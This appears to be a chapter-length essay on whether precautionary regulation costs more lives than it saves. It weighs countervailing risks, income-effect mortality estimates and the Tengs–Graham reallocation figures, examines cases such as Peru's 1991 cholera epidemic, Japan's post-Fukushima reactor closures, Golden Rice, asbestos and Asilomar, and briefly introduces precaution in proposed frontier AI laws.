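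## How a precaution can cost more lives than it saves

Refusing the potato pesticide could kill people even if officials never lost sight of the contaminated wells. Farmers might spray something worse, the public would lose whatever protection the new product offered, and the expense would leave somebody with less money to spend on staying healthy. None of this depends on the four premises of the diversion argument. One line of accounting covers it:

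net lives saved = target risk removed − countervailing risks − benefits forgone − deaths caused by the expense.

Suppose that refusing a new pesticide prevents 40 deaths from cancer over ten years, but continued use of the older spray causes 15. The new pesticide also needs fewer rounds of spraying, which would have prevented 5 fatal farm accidents, so the refusal saves 20 lives before its expense is counted. If the refusal costs $220 million, that expense leads to about 2 deaths on one published estimate and about 30 on another. The refusal therefore either saves 18 lives or causes 10 more deaths than it prevents.

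An analyst weighing the effects of a precaution can easily count the same death twice. Asbestos makes very good brake linings, so a ban that protects workers from cancer might cause more road deaths. The analyst can count those deaths as countervailing risks, as the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener does in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), or as lost benefits of asbestos, but not as both.

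Wiener compares regulation to medicine to distinguish countervailing risks from the effects of expense. A drug would have side effects even if it were free. Its price causes a different problem, because money spent on one patient is not available for another. Similarly, a cheap regulation can have terrible side effects, and a very expensive one may have none.

### Four kinds of risk trade-off

In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), Wiener and John Graham, who then ran the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, sorted countervailing risks into four types. Daniel Esty explains in a review, *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), that the types depend on whether the new danger resembles the old one and whether it threatens the same people.

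| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset: an airbag protects drivers in crashes but occasionally kills one | Risk transfer: a passenger airbag protects adults but can kill a child |
| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution: less chlorine in drinking water means less cancer but more infection | Risk transformation: cleaning up a toxic site protects neighbours from cancer but exposes workers to accidents |

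The airbag figures Wiener reports show how much these effects vary in size. By 1997, driver-side airbags in the United States had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, or about one child for every five people saved. Making the bags less forceful would spare some children but save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag could protect both groups better, so a regulator who notices the trade-off early can ask engineers for a design that avoids it.

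A chapter in *Risk vs. Risk* concludes that the extra infections from reducing chlorination would probably outweigh the cancers prevented. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that cleaning up a single toxic site may take thousands of hours of work with heavy earth-moving equipment and reduce the original risk very little. Wiener adds that only part of the danger to workers should be counted, since they would have faced some risk in any other job.

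Graham and Wiener think regulators often overlook such effects because each agency has a narrow remit and the people harmed may have no one to represent them. But a long list of examples does not show that most precautions backfire. Wiener does not vouch for every case on his list, and he is almost sure that three decades of American risk regulation had done more good than harm, though he admits this is hard to test. In *Redistributing Risk*, Chris Whipple describes the pesticide EDB, whose main substitutes may have been no safer and had been studied less. He also says that many safety measures, if not most, reduce risk without obviously shifting it elsewhere.

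### Learning from mistakes

The benefits of an unapproved product are hard to estimate because nobody can identify the people it would have saved. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. He thought the loss from refusing a product extended well beyond that product, because the refusal also stops the learning that would have made later products safer. People whom those later products would have saved may die as a result.

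Wildavsky preferred resilience to anticipation as a general strategy. *Risk and Safety*, an article credited to him and Adam Wildavsky, says that anticipation works only if officials know what harm to expect, how probable it is and which remedies are effective. Resilience requires less foresight because it depends on wealth, knowledge and organisation that people can apply to a problem nobody predicted.

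The argument is strong when mistakes are small, appear quickly and have an obvious cause. Mistakes need to be small because a society learns nothing useful from a loss it cannot recover from. The harm from asbestos did not appear quickly. Its cancers took decades to develop, and by then millions of people had breathed the dust. The damage from chlorofluorocarbons had no obvious cause, since nobody who used a spray can could have noticed its effect on the ozone layer.

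Martin Katzman, who reviewed the book for the Cato Institute's *Cato Journal*, admired it but thought that good risk management needs both strategies. He recommended prevention for familiar technologies with limited dangers, and a general capacity to respond for unfamiliar ones, where prediction is difficult or impossible. This advice conflicts with the strong form of the precautionary principle, which demands the most foresight about technologies whose effects are hardest to predict. But a capacity to respond is of little use against irreversible harm.

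### Richer is safer

Wildavsky also argued that wealth makes people safer. In *Richer is Safer* (1980), he observed that from 1870 to 1970 every increase in industrialisation and wealth had come with greater safety from accidents and disease, "except possibly at the highest levels". Richer people can buy better food, housing and medical care. Sunstein relied on the same link when he included deaths from lost income among the possible harms of the stricter arsenic limit.

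Katzman agreed that richer people live longer on average but doubted that small changes in wealth always affect how long people live. Utah was poorer than Nevada, for example, yet its residents lived much longer. His objection matters because regulations change each person's wealth only slightly. A rule costing $1 billion takes about $3 from each American, and the health gains that came with a century of economic growth are poor evidence of how losing $3 affects anyone's health.

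Estimates of the income effect, the deaths caused by this loss of income, differ widely. Miller and Conko estimate one death for every $7.25 million of regulatory cost, so the $1 billion rule would cause about 138 deaths. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, by the economists James Broughel and Kip Viscusi (2021), gives a central estimate of $108.5 million per death, or about 9 deaths from the same rule. Its range of $83.1 million to $133.8 million implies between 7 and 12 deaths.

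Inflation explains part of the difference. In an earlier paper, *Death by Regulation* (2017), Broughel and Viscusi trace the $7.25 million to a 1990 study by the decision scientist Ralph Keeney, who used 1980 dollars. Miller and Conko repeated the number in 2001 without mentioning its date. In 2015 dollars, Keeney's figure is $18.8 million, and Broughel and Viscusi's central estimate is $99.3 million. At those values, the rule would cause 53 deaths by Keeney's method and 10 by Broughel and Viscusi's.

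The rest of the gap comes from the methods. Keeney compared incomes with death rates in different neighbourhoods and treated the whole relationship as an effect of income. But illness also makes people poorer, and education may make them both richer and healthier. His method therefore probably exaggerates the number of deaths caused by lower incomes.

Broughel and Viscusi avoid the correlation and start from what people pay for safety. If 100,000 people each pay $94 to reduce their own risk of death by one in 100,000, they spend $9.4 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. Broughel and Viscusi then estimate that people spend about 8 to 12 cents less on health for each dollar of income they lose. Dividing $9.4 million by those fractions gives a loss of between $75.4 million and $123.2 million for each death.

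Their claim that any rule costing more than $123.2 million per life saved is counterproductive "with significant confidence" is too strong. To get the 8 to 12 cents, they multiply the share of income spent on healthcare, between 10.9 and 17.8 per cent, by 0.7, a measure of how strongly health spending responds to income. One review they cite puts this measure between 0.4 and 0.8, and another researcher uses 1.6. Combining the lowest figures gives one death per $216 million, and the highest give one per $33 million. Even if the model is right, the $1 billion rule could cause anywhere from 5 to 30 deaths.

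### Does losing income kill people?

Economists have tried to answer this by studying people whose incomes changed for reasons unrelated to their health. Broughel and Viscusi review many such studies, and the results conflict. Deaths fell by 2 per cent in American counties four or more years after a Native American casino opened. One study of Swedish lottery players found that winning reduced the chance of dying, but a later one found no effect on adult mortality. A change in American pension law gave people born before 1917 higher payments than those born afterwards, and the people who received more had the higher death rate. Other researchers concluded that changes in income do not predict changes in health among people with the same education.

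Broughel and Viscusi reply that most studies finding no effect of income on survival cover only a few years, leave out children or ignore mental health. Poverty in childhood may do damage that appears decades later, and education may be one of the ways a family's income protects its children. This is plausible, and it would be surprising if income had no effect at all on survival. But when effects are delayed or indirect, their size is very hard to measure.

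It is also unclear whether small financial losses harm health. The economists Paul Portney and Robert Stavins argued that a regulation is likely to damage health only when it causes large losses, as when people lose their jobs. The usual calculation assumes instead that taking $3 from each of 330 million people causes as many deaths as taking the same total in larger amounts from fewer people. Wildavsky and Wildavsky criticise regulators for similarly assuming that no dose of a carcinogen is too small to cause some cancers, and anyone who rejects that assumption needs a reason to accept the one about money.

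### The 60,000 lives

Income-effect calculations compare a regulation with letting people keep the money it costs. A more ambitious calculation estimates how many lives the same money could save if governments, doctors and companies spent it on the most effective safety measures.

*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) uses published estimates to calculate the net cost per year of life saved for 587 measures in the United States. The median was $42,000 overall. It was $19,000 for medical care and $48,000 for injury prevention, but $2.8 million for the control of toxic substances.

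Tengs and Graham then took the 185 measures with national figures and asked experts how widely each was used. As Tengs reports in a paper for the NCPA, a think tank, the measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective of them would have saved 1,230,000 years. Tengs and Graham estimated that this would have saved 60,200 more lives a year, and Graham used the term "statistical murder" for the failure to save them.

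In one of Tengs's examples, controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million for each year of life saved. Moving $45,000 a year from that programme to sickle cell screening would cover the one in five Black newborns who were not being screened and save 192 years of life annually.

In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling found a serious problem with the larger estimate. The 185 measures included 90 environmental ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency had put only 11 of those into effect, so there was no spending on the other 79 to redirect. Tengs answered that the study had assumed no implementation for 20 of the 185 measures. Even if all 20 were environmental, the study still treated at least 59 measures that never took effect as partly or fully in use.

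Tengs said that, according to the experts, companies might have adopted some of these controls without any rule. Heinzerling considers this implausible because the controls were so expensive and would mostly have benefited other people. She is right to demand evidence, and the published study did not list the measures it had counted as in use.

The most expensive item on the list was control of chloroform from paper mills, at $99 billion per year of life saved, and no agency had even proposed it. Agencies had often rejected expensive controls because the costs seemed to exceed the benefits. The high median cost for toxin control therefore partly reflects rules that officials sensibly decided against. The list also included some measures more than once, at very different costs. Emission controls at glass plants, for example, appeared at both $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved.

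Heinzerling also objects to how the study counted benefits. It left out non-fatal illness and damage to nature, and it discounted future years of life by 5 per cent annually, so that a year saved 42 years from now counted as about an eighth of a year. Such discounting makes cancer prevention look worse than accident prevention. Some discounting may be defensible, but the choice of rate greatly affects the ranking.

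More than half of the possible gain came from medicine, and less than 2 per cent from moving resources within the Environmental Protection Agency. So even if the figure of 60,000 lives is correct, it mostly supports better healthcare spending. Heinzerling, who had opposed Graham's appointment as the White House's chief reviewer of regulations, accuses him of using the figure to attack regulators. Tengs herself denied that the studies had evaluated the regulatory system.

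Some measures save far more lives per dollar than others, even if Tengs and Graham's total is wrong. The sickle cell example would still hold if the true gain from reallocation were a tenth of their estimate. But their total assumes the best possible use of the money, and cancelling a precaution may not release any money for that use.

### When the sums are useful

Wildavsky wanted every safety rule to save more people than it killed. Many of the more expensive American regulations fail this test, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*. One study cited by Broughel and Viscusi found that more than half of the 24 federal rules in its sample increased deaths, although the 24 together reduced them.

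By Broughel and Viscusi's figures, the expense of a rule rarely causes more deaths than the rule prevents. The nine air-pollution regulations they examined had average costs between $200,000 and $24 million per life saved, well below their threshold of roughly $100 million. The stricter arsenic limit also looks better by their 2021 estimate, which implies that its cost of $200 million a year would cause about two deaths. Even the lowest estimate of its benefit was six lives saved.

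The accounting is most useful when there are data for every important term. Researchers who studied a possible ban on harvesting oysters in the Gulf of Mexico estimated that it would prevent about 17 deaths a year from food poisoning and cause 8 to 12 through the fishermen's lost income. The ban would therefore save a net 5 to 9 lives a year. An official could reasonably look for a cheaper measure, such as warning the people most at risk. The researchers used an older, higher estimate of how many deaths lost income causes, and a lower one would increase the net number of lives saved.

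The sums are much less useful when nobody can estimate the target risk, because the result then depends on what the analyst assumes about it. A regulator usually has some idea of what a restriction will cost but may have no idea how many people a new technology would harm. If the analyst enters zero for the unproven harm and a definite number for the expense, every precaution appears to kill people, but almost every precaution appears to save lives if the analyst enters the worst case.

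It is more honest to calculate the break-even probability, above which a restriction saves lives on balance. Suppose a $1 billion restriction would fully prevent a harm that, if real, would kill 10,000 people. Counting only deaths caused by the expense, the break-even probability is 0.09 per cent by Broughel and Viscusi's estimate, or 1.4 per cent by Miller and Conko's. If all the experts put the probability of the harm above 5 per cent, their disagreements don't affect the answer. If their estimates run from 0.01 to 10 per cent, the calculation cannot settle the question, but officials can still see how likely they would have to believe the harm is to justify the restriction. They also need evidence that the restriction works, because the required probability doubles if it prevents only half the harm.

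For a threat to all eight billion people alive, the break-even probability falls to about one in 900 million by the first estimate and one in 58 million by the second. Almost any threat someone can describe, even a fanciful one, would meet that threshold, so the income effect doesn't help in choosing between precautions against threats of that scale. The decision then depends on how plausible the threat is, whether the precaution would reduce it, and whether it would create dangers or sacrifice benefits of comparable size.

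## Five historical cases

Peru's cholera epidemic of 1991 is probably the most cited example of precaution killing people. Critics also cite the closure of Japan's nuclear reactors and Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops, while defenders of precaution cite asbestos. The Asilomar conference of 1975 looks most like a case of precaution diverting attention from other risks, because the biologists there discussed laboratory accidents but left out weapons. Some of the best-known claims about these cases are wrong, and others support a different conclusion from the one people usually draw.

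### Chlorine and cholera in Peru

Cholera reached Peru in January 1991, after a century without the disease in the Americas. Peru had 300,000 cases in the first year, according to *Learning from low income countries* (Curioso, Miranda and Kimball, 2004). By mid-November, 2,720 Peruvians had died of the disease, according to Biology Pages' *Chlorination and the Law of Unintended Consequences*.

Chlorine kills bacteria in drinking water and keeps working in the pipes after the water leaves the treatment plant. It also reacts with organic matter in the water to form trihalomethanes, a group of chemicals that includes chloroform, which causes tumours in rodents. *Trihalomethanes and Other By-Products Formed by Chlorination of Drinking Water* (Singer, 1993) reports that chemists found these chemicals in drinking water in 1974 and that the United States has regulated them since 1979.

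Critics say that Peruvian officials cut back chlorination after reading about its cancer risk in studies by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The journalist Michael Fumento told the story in Reason's *Dirty Water* (1996), in which a Peruvian congressman accused the agency and American environmentalists of sacrificing the poor. Miller and Conko later used it to argue against the precautionary principle. If the story is true, the officials accepted a much larger risk to avoid a small one. The 2,720 cholera deaths, in a population of 22 million, were about 124 per million. By the agency's most pessimistic estimate, chlorination by-products would have caused fewer than 3 cancer deaths per million a year, according to Biology Pages.

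Early accounts differ on who stopped chlorinating. Down To Earth's *Confronting cholera in Peru* says many cities did. PoolSolutions' *Risks Misjudged in Cholera Epidemic*, which draws on a report in *Nature*, describes the halt in one place as affecting much of the country's drinking water and in another as affecting many of Lima's wells.

Tickner and Gouveia-Vigeant (2005), in *The 1991 cholera epidemic in Peru*, reviewed the literature and investigations from Iquitos and Trujillo, and interviewed leading Peruvian researchers on infectious disease. They found no decision to stop chlorinating water because of by-products, and there was little chlorination outside Lima. They blamed the epidemic on poor sanitation, poor separation of drinking water from sewage, and inadequate systems for treating and distributing water.

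Tickner defends the precautionary principle, so he had a reason to want this result. But Peruvian health researchers had reported much the same thing twelve years earlier. *The Peruvian cholera epidemic and the role of chlorination in its control* (Salazar-Lindo, Alegre and colleagues, 1993) describes a Ministry of Health study of the same two cities, which found badly built and badly run water systems where leaks and illegal connections let in enough contamination to offset any chlorine. *Cholera in Piura, Peru* reports that investigators in a third city found little or no chlorine in the municipal water and faecal bacteria in six of the ten wells they tested. Cholera also spread there through food, and eating from street vendors multiplied the odds of illness by about 24.

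Fear of by-products may still have slowed chlorination somewhere. Hansen and Tickner's review of alleged false alarms lists the Peruvian outbreak among the cases where the science is unsettled. This is odd, because the review has a separate category for alarms that led to no regulation and, judging by Tickner's own earlier paper, Peru belongs there. At most, the fear contributed slightly to an epidemic with much larger causes.

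The critics' version would be an example of countervailing risk. In the documented version, governments neglected an old, well-understood danger because they lacked pipes and treatment works. Tickner and Gouveia-Vigeant say that concern about by-products masked more important obstacles to extending chlorination, which would be a mild form of attention displacement. But Peru's water systems were in poor condition long before concern about chloroform could have distracted anyone, and the United States had limited the by-products for more than a decade while continuing to chlorinate.

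### Japan's reactors and the price of heating

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Within 14 months every reactor in Japan had stopped. Two reactors at the Ohi plant ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, and no others restarted until August 2015. Power companies burned imported coal, gas and oil instead, which cost about 3.1 trillion yen more a year.

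Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, argue that closing Japan's nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident killed people by raising electricity prices. They used data from Japan's 21 largest cities from 2007 to 2014.

The economists first examine electricity prices. Each region had a single power company, which needed the government's permission to raise prices and had to show that its costs justified the increase. Price changes therefore reflected the supply of fuel rather than demand for electricity, so the economists can treat them almost as an experiment. Prices rose most where companies had to replace a lot of nuclear power with expensive fuel. By December 2014 they had risen by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region, which had got 28 per cent of its electricity from reactors, and by 15 per cent in Chugoku, which had got 3 per cent.

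When the price of electricity rose by 10 per cent, households used about 3 per cent less, after a delay of a month or two while the bills arrived. They responded more in winter than in summer. Most Japanese homes outside the north use electricity for heating.

The last step is the effect on mortality. An extra day below freezing raised the death rate by about 0.67 per cent compared with a mild day, mostly through heart and circulatory disease. The effect was larger when electricity cost more. Neidell and his co-authors found that electricity prices made no such difference in warm or mild weather, where they did not expect one. They also found no difference between 0 and 4°C, although those temperatures raised deaths too, so the pattern is slightly less consistent.

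They estimate from these results that freezing weather caused 1,683 deaths a year in the 21 cities after the accident, and that 320 of those would not have happened without the rise in prices. The 320 deaths a year come to 1,280 over four years.

| Cause of death | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dearer electricity, 21 cities, 2011–2014 | 1,280 | Statistical model |
| Dearer electricity, all Japan, 2011–2014 | More than 4,500 | Extrapolation from cities with 28 per cent of the population |
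| Evacuation, to March 2015 | 1,232 | A newspaper's interviews with local governments |
| Radiation, over the long term | 130 | Projection |

The national figure depends on the assumption that people in small towns face the same weather and respond to prices in the same way as people in big cities, which may not be true in colder areas, where more homes burn kerosene. It also depends on the closures having caused the whole rise in prices. But prices rose by 14 per cent in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, partly because oil passed $100 a barrel in 2012. If Tokyo's prices would have risen by as much anyway, the closures account for less than two-thirds of the increase there, and reducing the national estimate in proportion leaves about 2,800 deaths. This correction is probably too large, because the oil price has more effect in a region that depends entirely on fossil fuel. The estimate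 also leaves out deaths from the smoke of the extra coal and oil, which would raise it.

Neidell and colleagues conclude that closing the reactors contributed to more deaths than the accident did. The numbers support this, but it is the wrong comparison for judging the decision, because closing the other reactors could only prevent deaths from a future accident. Also, most of the deaths attributed to the accident resulted from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution.

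A better test is the break-even probability, which is how likely an accident had to be for the closures to prevent as many deaths as they caused. Suppose the closures caused 4,500 deaths in four years and ruled out any further accident. If the next accident were as deadly as Fukushima, with about 1,360 deaths from evacuation and radiation, the closures would have caused more deaths than they prevented even if that accident had been certain. If it killed 100,000 people, the closures would have prevented more deaths than they caused only if its probability over the four years was above 4.5 per cent. That is very high for such an event, so the closures look like a mistake on this count, though the government could have kept the reactors shut and paid for old people's heating.

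The revised abstract of *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) still links prices to winter deaths but no longer compares those deaths with deaths from the accident.

The case is strong evidence that the expense of a precaution can cause deaths. It also suggests that estimates based on the income effect understate the danger when a precaution raises the price of something people need. At 100 yen to the dollar, the extra fuel cost about $31 billion a year. Broughel and Viscusi's American figure implies that this expense would cause about 290 deaths a year, while the Japanese estimate is more than 1,100.

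The Japanese case is much weaker evidence that precaution diverts attention from other risks. Neidell and colleagues suggest that a nuclear disaster is vivid, whereas nobody can identify a particular person killed by the price of electricity. This probably helps explain why the government accepted the trade-off. But they do not show that Japanese officials had been doing more about winter deaths before 2011, or would have done more if they had been less worried about the reactors.

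### Europe's moratorium and Golden Rice

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 five member states announced that they would block approvals until there were rules for labelling and tracing the products. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe.

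When the moratorium began, people had been eating modified crops for only a few years. By 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had reviewed two decades of evidence and found no substantiated sign that the crops on sale were worse for human health than conventional ones. In 2013 Hansen and Tickner still counted modified organisms as an unsettled case. In the same volume, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* lists Europe's rules on modified organisms among five examples of precautionary action, and says such examples show the principle's value in reducing harm. But if the danger is unsettled, nobody can yet say that the rules reduced harm.

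Europeans had plenty to eat, so the moratorium itself probably caused few deaths there. Critics point to poorer countries, and above all to Golden Rice, which scientists modified to produce beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A blinds and kills young children in places where people eat mainly rice.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, used a model of option value to study the delay in India. They inferred from the length of the delay how large the government must have thought the crop's possible costs were. According to *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, they estimated that the delay had led to the loss of 1,424,000 years of life since 2002, equivalent to about 24,000 children each losing 60 years.

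The figure depends heavily on when the rice could have reached farmers. Wesseler and Zilberman treat it as available from early 2000. But the version announced that year contained very little beta-carotene, and a much richer one did not appear until 2005. Breeders then had to cross it into local varieties, and in Philippine field trials one leading version yielded less than ordinary rice. If the losses were spread evenly over a decade, starting six years later would remove 60 per cent of them. In practice, farmers would have adopted the rice gradually, so the reduction would be larger.

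Greenpeace calls Golden Rice a failure because it had made no impact on vitamin A deficiency after almost 20 years of development. Ingo Potrykus, who helped create it, replies that the opposition caused nearly all of the delay, according to Eco-Business' *A Golden Rice Opportunity*. Both can be partly right, because rules that make field trials slow and expensive also slow the breeding. In *Golden Rice* (2016), the economists Wesseler and Zilberman answered their critics and stood by the conclusion that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy years of life. Their *Golden Rice could help relieve vitamin A deficiency* also argues that the alternatives are likely to be expensive. The Philippines approved the rice for farmers in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

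The delay very probably caused deaths, though fewer than the estimate implies. Those deaths belong under lost benefits, since health workers kept handing out vitamin A capsules during the dispute and nobody has shown that officials' worries about modified genes reduced the number they handed out. Greenpeace has made the diversion argument against the rice itself, saying the money spent developing it would have done more good in programmes that already worked.

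Research on the dangers of new technology also took up little of the available money. Over about two decades the EU spent €28.5 billion on research into nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, about 3 per cent of it on possible hazards, according to the European Environment Agency. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture spent $1.8 billion on biotechnology research from 1992 to 2002, about 1 per cent of it on risk. Moving all the risk money to nutrition would have provided less than $2 million a year. The larger cost of precaution was the crop testing required of companies and breeders.

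### Asbestos and the count of false alarms

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1906 a French inspector described about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile mills. The same year a London doctor told a British government inquiry about a patient who claimed to be the last survivor of ten people from one workroom. The doctor had only the patient's word for this, and he added that employers now took more trouble over dust. Nobody checked, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

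*Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, follows the story from there to the bans of 1998 and 1999 in Britain and the European Union. By 1918 North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930 a government study found lung scarring in 66 per cent of British workers with 20 years or more in the industry. Parliament's dust rules took effect in 1931 but covered only part of the manufacturing process, and inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, and the company's directors tried to stop him publishing.

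Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to develop. Dust levels usually fell in the meantime, so a company could always answer evidence of past harm by saying that its factories were now cleaner. Nobody could prove the company wrong for another few decades. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". In 1955, More's triage rule would have favoured putting more asbestos into buildings, because fires were a proven danger while asbestos cancers were still in dispute.

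The estimate that 34,000 Dutch lives could have been saved comes from a 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands. It compares the actual 1993 ban with a hypothetical one in 1965. The earlier ban would have prevented 34,000 of an expected 52,600 cases between 1969 and 2030, and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs.

The total may be too high. *The Tragedy of Asbestos* (2005), from the Dutch Socialist Party, gives 7,000 deaths up to that time and about 12,000 more over the next 25 years. Those 19,000 deaths are probably only the ones from mesothelioma. Asbestos causes at least as many lung cancers, which would bring the total to 38,000 or more. If the earlier ban had prevented the same share of these deaths, it would have saved about 25,000 people, which is still a very large number for a small country.

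The date when the evidence became strong matters more here than the number of deaths. Randall describes the link between asbestos and mesothelioma as likely but unproven when the Dutch could have acted. Gee and Greenberg say that most experts accepted it by 1964, after investigators in South Africa had traced earlier asbestos exposure in 45 of 47 cases. On their dating, a ban in 1965 would have been ordinary prevention, and the 34,000 died because governments ignored good evidence. A precautionary ban would have come earlier, perhaps after Doll's study, and would have saved more people but been harder to justify. Even in 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* rejected a complete ban as ludicrous because asbestos prevented fires and made good brakes, although some American refineries had used mineral wool instead since the 1940s.

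Asbestos was the kind of old, familiar danger that critics say precaution leads officials to neglect, and officials did neglect it for most of a century. Gee and Greenberg attribute this to company profits, workers' fear for their jobs, weak enforcement and the long delay before people fell ill. They do not list preoccupation with a newer technology among the causes.

One history cannot show how often precaution is right. Hansen and Tickner tried to find out by checking 88 alleged false alarms, and did confirm only four. Their full list breaks down as follows:

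| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Science unsettled | 32 |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

Of the 32 cases that ended as a real risk or a false alarm, four, or one in eight, were false alarms. Dividing the four by all 88 cases gives only 5 per cent, but most of the 88 cannot count either way. If all the unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, and governments had regulated every one of them, the share would be 36 in 64, or 56 per cent. The data are compatible with any share in between.

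Some of the 28 "real" risks are also doubtful. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers counted a risk as real when regulators had only made a deliberately cautious assumption or a study had found an ambiguous statistical association. He was replying to an earlier version of the review, but the later one uses similar categories. One example is "asbestos in schools". The fact that asbestos kills does not establish how much danger undisturbed insulation posed to pupils, or whether removing it made them safer.

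Of the false alarms, swine flu comes closest to attention displacement. In 1976, after one soldier died at an army base in New Jersey, President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole American population. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a rare nerve disease, with 107 reported cases and six deaths. The feared epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner do not say which other health risks lost resources to the programme, or how much they lost, but they record that it left the country with a national disease surveillance system, which would have been useful against many of those risks.

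### Recombinant DNA and the Soviet programme

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to produce toxins. The other would put genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. No one had yet been harmed, but the usual laboratory bacterium was related to one that lives in the human gut, and nobody knew what would happen if a modified strain escaped.

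About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research but continued to rule out a few experiments. The precautions grew stricter with the estimated danger and included the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into formal guidelines in June 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as evidence built up that the dangers were smaller than people had feared. Human insulin from modified bacteria was on sale by 1982. Compared with other precautions, these were brief and imposed little burden, and they produced the knowledge that allowed officials to loosen them.

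The organisers of the Asilomar conference left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but within about two years its leaders had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that concealed a vast weapons programme. Its scientists worked on strains of plague and anthrax that antibiotics could not treat, organisms much like those Berg's letter had warned against making. Soviet biologists attended the conference. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

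The view that the biologists worried about the wrong thing is partly true of the conference itself, where time spent on laboratory design left less for discussing weapons. The conference lasted only four days, and the organisers wanted an agreement, which would have been harder to reach if military uses had been included. For several years afterwards, public argument about recombinant DNA in the United States was also mostly about leaks.

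But the dates are evidence against a larger effect. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and governments had negotiated the treaty before Berg wrote his letter. They had included no system of inspection, which was the treaty's main weakness. The Soviet leadership had also decided on its programme before the Asilomar meeting. The molecular biologists there could have passed a resolution against weapons, and perhaps should have, but they could not have discovered a secret programme and had no power to make the Soviet Union admit inspectors.

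Critics also face the problem that without the fear of accidents there would have been no conference, so the biologists would not have spent those four days on weapons instead. Concern about accidents gave the organisers an opportunity to discuss weapons, which they declined. To show displacement, a historian would need evidence that diplomats or intelligence agencies did less about Soviet weapons because scientists were busy with containment. That seems unlikely, since different people did the two jobs.

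### How the choice of cases decides the verdict

Read on their own, the European Environment Agency's case studies give the impression that governments nearly always act too late. By the agency's own count, only five of the 34 describe precautionary action, and most of the others concern hazards that had already done great damage. For its first volume, the agency asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none it considered suitable. Critics, by contrast, choose restrictions that seem to have gone wrong. Both methods favor the kind of case being sought, and neither gives the proportion of precautions that do more good than harm.

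Products that regulators rejected in their first year rarely become case studies, because no one can identify the people those products might have harmed or helped. A fairer sample would include every product that one agency considered over ten years, with the evidence available at the time of each decision. Researchers would still have to guess what the rejected products would have done, but they could not pick only the cases that suited their argument.

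Sampling would not settle the question of diversion, because a restriction can be a bad mistake without diverting attention from other risks. The Japanese closures and the delay of Golden Rice are good evidence for counting the harm that precautions do, but they don't show that officials neglected other risks as a result. Of the five cases, only Asilomar shows clear displacement, and only in its agenda. The swine flu programme, which is not one of the five, is a plausible instance within a single health service, where the same nurses and budget served several purposes. The 1976 accounts might show which other programmes lost staff or money that year, and how much.

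## Precaution in proposed AI laws

Legislators drafting rules for frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time, don't have the hindsight that helps people judge the asbestos rules and the closure of Japan's reactors. Their proposals range from a voluntary promise to a permanent ban. Like the Rio and Wingspread texts, the proposals differ in the threat that triggers the rule, the evidence required, the response, and the burden of proof.

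### Why AI strains the rule

An AI developer would replace its model several times during a six-year study, while a pesticide would remain the same molecule. *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026) reports a UN scientific panel's finding that AI performance on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 to 88 per cent in one year. Major laws usually take years to draft and pass. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year bar on state AI laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI," as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

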